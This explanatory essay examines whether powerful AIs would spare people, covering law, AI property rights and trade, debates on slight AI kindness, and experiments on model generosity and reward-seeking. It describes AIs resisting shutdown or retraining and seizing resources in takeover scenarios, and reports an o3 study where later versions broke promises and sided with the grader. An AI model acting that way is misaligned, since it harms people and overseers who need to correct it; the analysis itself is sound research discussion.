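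Suppose that 100 equally powerful AIs own 99 per cent of the world's property and people own 1 per cent. If the AIs divide people's share among themselves, each becomes about 1 per cent richer. But if this creates a 5 per cent chance that any given AI will later lose everything in the same way, each expects to lose 5 per cent of its property. A selfish AI would then leave people's property alone, even though people could do nothing to defend it. So something like the insurance argument could apply to AIs even though an AI can't become a disabled person, because it can become one of the weaker AIs.

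The argument depends on power being spread out. Grace points out that three agents who together are as strong as everyone else can plot much more easily than millions can, and an agent stronger than all the others combined doesn't need to plot. A hundred AIs might also be a hundred copies of one system, which could probably predict one another well enough to act together.

It is also unclear how much of the law's present stability comes from human compassion or conformity, which AIs might lack. The fact that nobody conspires to rob left-handed people is weak evidence of the law's strength, because hardly anybody wants to rob them. Grace suggests looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression, which she had not checked closely, was that such groups are treated badly but usually better than they would be without law. American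 courts have protected undocumented children, but Germany's law against murder did not save disabled patients.

### Law that leaves people out

AIs might keep the law among themselves and exclude people from it, and Grace's own argument suggests how. A Schelling point is an obvious choice that people can agree on without discussion, such as meeting under the station clock. If the most obvious line in society is the one between AIs and people, every AI can guess that robbing people won't lead to robbing AIs. In the example above, robbing people might then raise an AI's own risk by 0.1 per cent instead of 5, and it would gain ten times what it expected to lose.

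Human law has often protected the property and contracts of some groups while denying that protection to others. Courts in the American South enforced contracts between slave owners for generations, including contracts for the sale of people, while the people being sold could not own property. The United States broke treaties with Native American nations and took their land, and settlers went on trusting their own title deeds. Hanson hopes that cheating one group would cause the rest of contract law to break down, but that did not happen in either case.

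Grace therefore recommends making the division between people and robots less sharp, with a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, plenty of trade and friendship among them, and one set of laws for all. That might help, but the difference will be hard to hide because people will still need food and air and AIs won't.

AIs wouldn't necessarily have to break the law to harm people. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidise oxygen for everyone already alive, but people born later would have to buy it at the market price. Ten billion people would lose the vote by 10,000 to 1. The same reader added that hyperinflation could wipe out people's savings. Hanson's retirees would need laws protecting the air and the currency as well as their bank accounts.

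### Trading with AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations already can. They argue that these rights would give AIs a reason to want people around.

At present an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the company finds that the AI is pursuing the wrong goals, it will switch the AI off or retrain it. A capable AI that wants to achieve those goals therefore has reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs:

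| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for AIs, 0 for people |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0 for AIs, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. A peace treaty wouldn't help, since no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If every such deal is worth 3 to each side, then 1,667 deals give each side 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

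These numbers are only illustrative, and impatience can change the result. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, trading for ever adds up to only 300, and attacking is better. If an AI makes one deal a day and values next year's income 10 per cent less than this year's, the total is just over 10,000, and trading is better. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked should attack first.

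The proposal would restore people's leverage, so it stops working once AIs have nothing to gain from people. People could sell AIs their land and minerals, but only once. After that, people would have to sell their labor, and AIs might be better at every kind of work.

That alone would not end the trade, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI might similarly pay people to look after its servers so that it could use its computer chips for something more valuable.

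This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. If keeping a repairman alive takes five units of energy and a robot could do his job with one, an AI that is short of energy will use the robot. Salib and Goldstein expect that such an AI would seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A shortage of land could have the same effect, because a field can hold either wheat or solar panels.

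The trade also depends on war being destructive. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect to end up with 40 per cent, so both would prefer to split everything evenly. If the AIs had a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent, they could expect 98 per cent from fighting, so people could not bargain for more than about 2 per cent. If the AIs were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, people could not bargain for anything. In the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told Filan that the relevant AIs are strong enough to threaten people but not so strong that they have nothing to fear.

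Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs some other rights, such as the right to copy themselves freely, because AIs that multiplied or improved very quickly could soon stop needing the bargain. People would have to be strong enough to enforce those limits.

Being needed might not be enough to protect people anyway. In the model, an attack ends all trade, but AIs could instead take over and force people to keep working, as slaveholders did. Trade would also not directly help a severely disabled person with no work to sell, who would still depend on other people's earnings and goodwill.

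### Whether a slight concern would be enough

If neither law nor trade protects people, their fate depends on what AIs care about. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI with no concern for people would kill them while using the Earth's resources. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that even a tiny amount of concern might save them, because sparing them would take so few resources.

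Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's present income is about $100 a year. He pointed out that people would happily spend more than that on many things they hardly care about, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought Soares had no good argument for putting it at 99 per cent.

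Christiano also thinks kindness may not be so rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, had listed accidents of human evolution that made people kind, such as living among relatives and needing to trade favours. Christiano answered that if ten unrelated influences pushed humans towards kindness, other minds would probably have some of their own. For instance, AIs learn to imitate human writing, and their developers reward them for being kind to people.

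Soares mainly doubts that the concern would take the right form. An AI might care slightly about satisfying the wishes of weak creatures and grant whatever people asked for, in which case only people who worded their wishes very carefully would survive. Or it might use its trillionth to make creatures it liked better than people. He suspects that humans would be no more reliable. He thinks that if we met a young alien species, we would teach them about friendship instead of giving them what they wanted.

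Christiano found this unconvincing. He argued that someone who tries to help and sees that the recipients hate it will normally try something else, and that noticing people don't want to die takes no deep philosophy. Soares partly conceded, and came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but change them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky made a different argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, that an AI wouldn't spare the Earth merely because it would lose little by doing so. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. The same fraction of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and he won't send you $77 just because you ask.

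Eliezer Yudkowsky compares expecting a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to expecting Bernard Arnault to give someone $77 because he is rich. Arnault wouldn't do that, but he probably wouldn't kill someone for $77 either. Most people see a great difference between refusing to give and taking what somebody already has, and Earth already has its sunlight. An AI might not see that difference. Arnault's family and company also pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, over two million times as much as the $77. The very rich do spend large sums on things they care about, so people would have to hope that an AI cared about them the way Arnault cared about the cathedral.

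Low cost did not protect PEPFAR from cuts, and Christiano's own estimate still leaves a substantial chance of disaster. AIs fighting one another might not be able to spare even a few days to protect people, and a fairly weak AI might kill people because it couldn't take over any other way. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also guesses that about half of all people would die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction, though neither these figures nor Christiano's estimate come from data. Soares and Yudkowsky are much gloomier. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI would kill everyone (*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*). They explain in *Resources for Chapter 5* that they think AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

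Another participant in the debate asked why an AI with a trace of kindness shouldn't also have a trace of spite, or of pleasure in power over others. Christiano thinks spite is less likely, since an AI would gain little from it in training. But he accepts one argument against expecting kindness. Evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to notice when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers continue to train an AI as it gets cleverer. If kindness lowers its reward, further training may remove the kindness.

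### How people treat animals

People have roughly the power over animals that such AIs would have over people, and they use it very inconsistently.

As machines replaced working horses, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from over 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that horses survived after they stopped being economically useful because some people like them. He thinks nobody knows how to make an AI like people in that way. On this evidence, affection can replace usefulness, but only for a small part of the population. Many of the remaining horses probably have easier lives than the ones that pulled carts.

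Chickens are very useful to people, which has made them extremely numerous but has not led people to treat them well. Farmers kill tens of billions of them a year, mostly after short lives in crowded sheds.

People protect some animals they don't need. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, though most countries gave up little because few still had much use for whale oil. People have ignored many other species. According to a 2018 estimate by Yinon Bar-On and colleagues, only about 4 per cent of the world's mammals by weight are wild, and nearly all the rest are people and livestock. Farmers usually cleared forests because they wanted the land rather than because they hated the animals there, and Soares expects an indifferent AI to destroy people in the same way.

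Even affection can cause harm. People love pugs, but have bred them with such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Soares fears a similar outcome, in which an AI cares about people and remakes them to its own taste.

People would have some advantages over animals, because they can say what they want and make agreements, and because AIs learn from human writing. But they would be worse placed in other ways. Humans, unlike AIs, evolved to care for helpless babies, and some of that feeling extends to animals such as pandas. Humans also leave most ants alone because destroying every nest would be too much trouble, but clearing land of people might be no trouble for an AI that had a use for all of it.

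### Language models that divide money

Language models can play the same games in which people gave money to powerless strangers. In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei, Matthew Jackson and colleagues reported that when ChatGPT played differently from ordinary people, it tended to be more generous and cooperative. Newer experiments suggest several reasons not to draw strong conclusions from this generosity.

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which models play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. A model that offered much less in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, would seem to be giving in the ultimatum game to avoid refusals, like the self-interested students in Leiden. But the dollars are imaginary and a model can't spend them, so it loses nothing by giving half of them away, whereas a student gives up a small amount of real money.

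In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers vary one word in a model's instructions, telling it that it is either a "generous" or an "egoistic" decision maker, and then ask it to divide $100 with another player. If a model's generosity depends on an instruction like this, the recipient depends on whoever writes the instruction for protection.

Mood can also affect how much a model gives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models play the dictator game with $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering gave more when researchers had put them in a "sad" state, as sad people tend to do. Models that answer immediately reacted less consistently.

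*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) suggests that people share in dictator games because breaking a rule of equal division makes them uncomfortable. A model may have learned to follow the rule from human writing without feeling that discomfort. This doesn't have to matter to the recipient as long as the model keeps following the rule, but without the discomfort, it is harder to predict when the model would stop.

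A more basic problem is that only the recipient in these games is powerless. The researchers can see every offer, and the developers can retrain any model whose offers they dislike.

### Pleasing the grader

To find out whether a model behaves well because of its own values or because it is being scored, researchers have to make the two conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 model. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at many tasks, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims only for a good score will act identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

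The researchers trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and staff memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leaders preferred single ones. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then used the marks the grader preferred in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over its developers'. The researchers chose trivial points of style so that no right answer would influence the result.

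They repeated this at four stages of o3's reinforcement learning, using versions without safety training. They also set the grader against users and, as a control, against fictional European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders and European law. The balance among those three changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either break the promise or fail at its task. The documents described the grader as rewarding either finished tasks or honesty, and OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite. The versions broke their promise this often:

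| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what seemed likely to earn a good score, though the late version would have looked more trustworthy in a test that made it obvious the grader wanted honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave the model a reason to falsify reports to a regulator.

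When the researchers tried the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, it usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but on some tasks it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model favoured the grader. The rise during o3's training was clear on some coding tasks but uncertain on others. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the one that the public used.

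Still, the late version resembles an official who is kind to disabled people because voters are watching. Højmark and colleagues warn that seeking reward fails as a safeguard when oversight "is absent, imperfect, or no longer has leverage". A model that seeks approval only to avoid retraining has no reason to seek it once nobody can retrain it, and one that wants approval for its own sake might try to take control of the grading.

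These results are much weaker evidence about what a model would do if nobody could grade or correct it. The late version might fall back on decent habits learned from human writing, or on something else. Researchers can't find out just by telling a model that it is beyond correction, because it may treat the claim as a test. When Højmark and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, to choose between pleasing users and pleasing a grader, it treated the choice as a test and sided with the users.

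Researchers could perhaps use invented documents to convince a model that nobody can correct it any more. But the model would still be far weaker than one able to rule people, and any kindness it showed would be evidence only about that stage of its training. For example, the early version of o3 would have been a poor guide to how the late version behaved.
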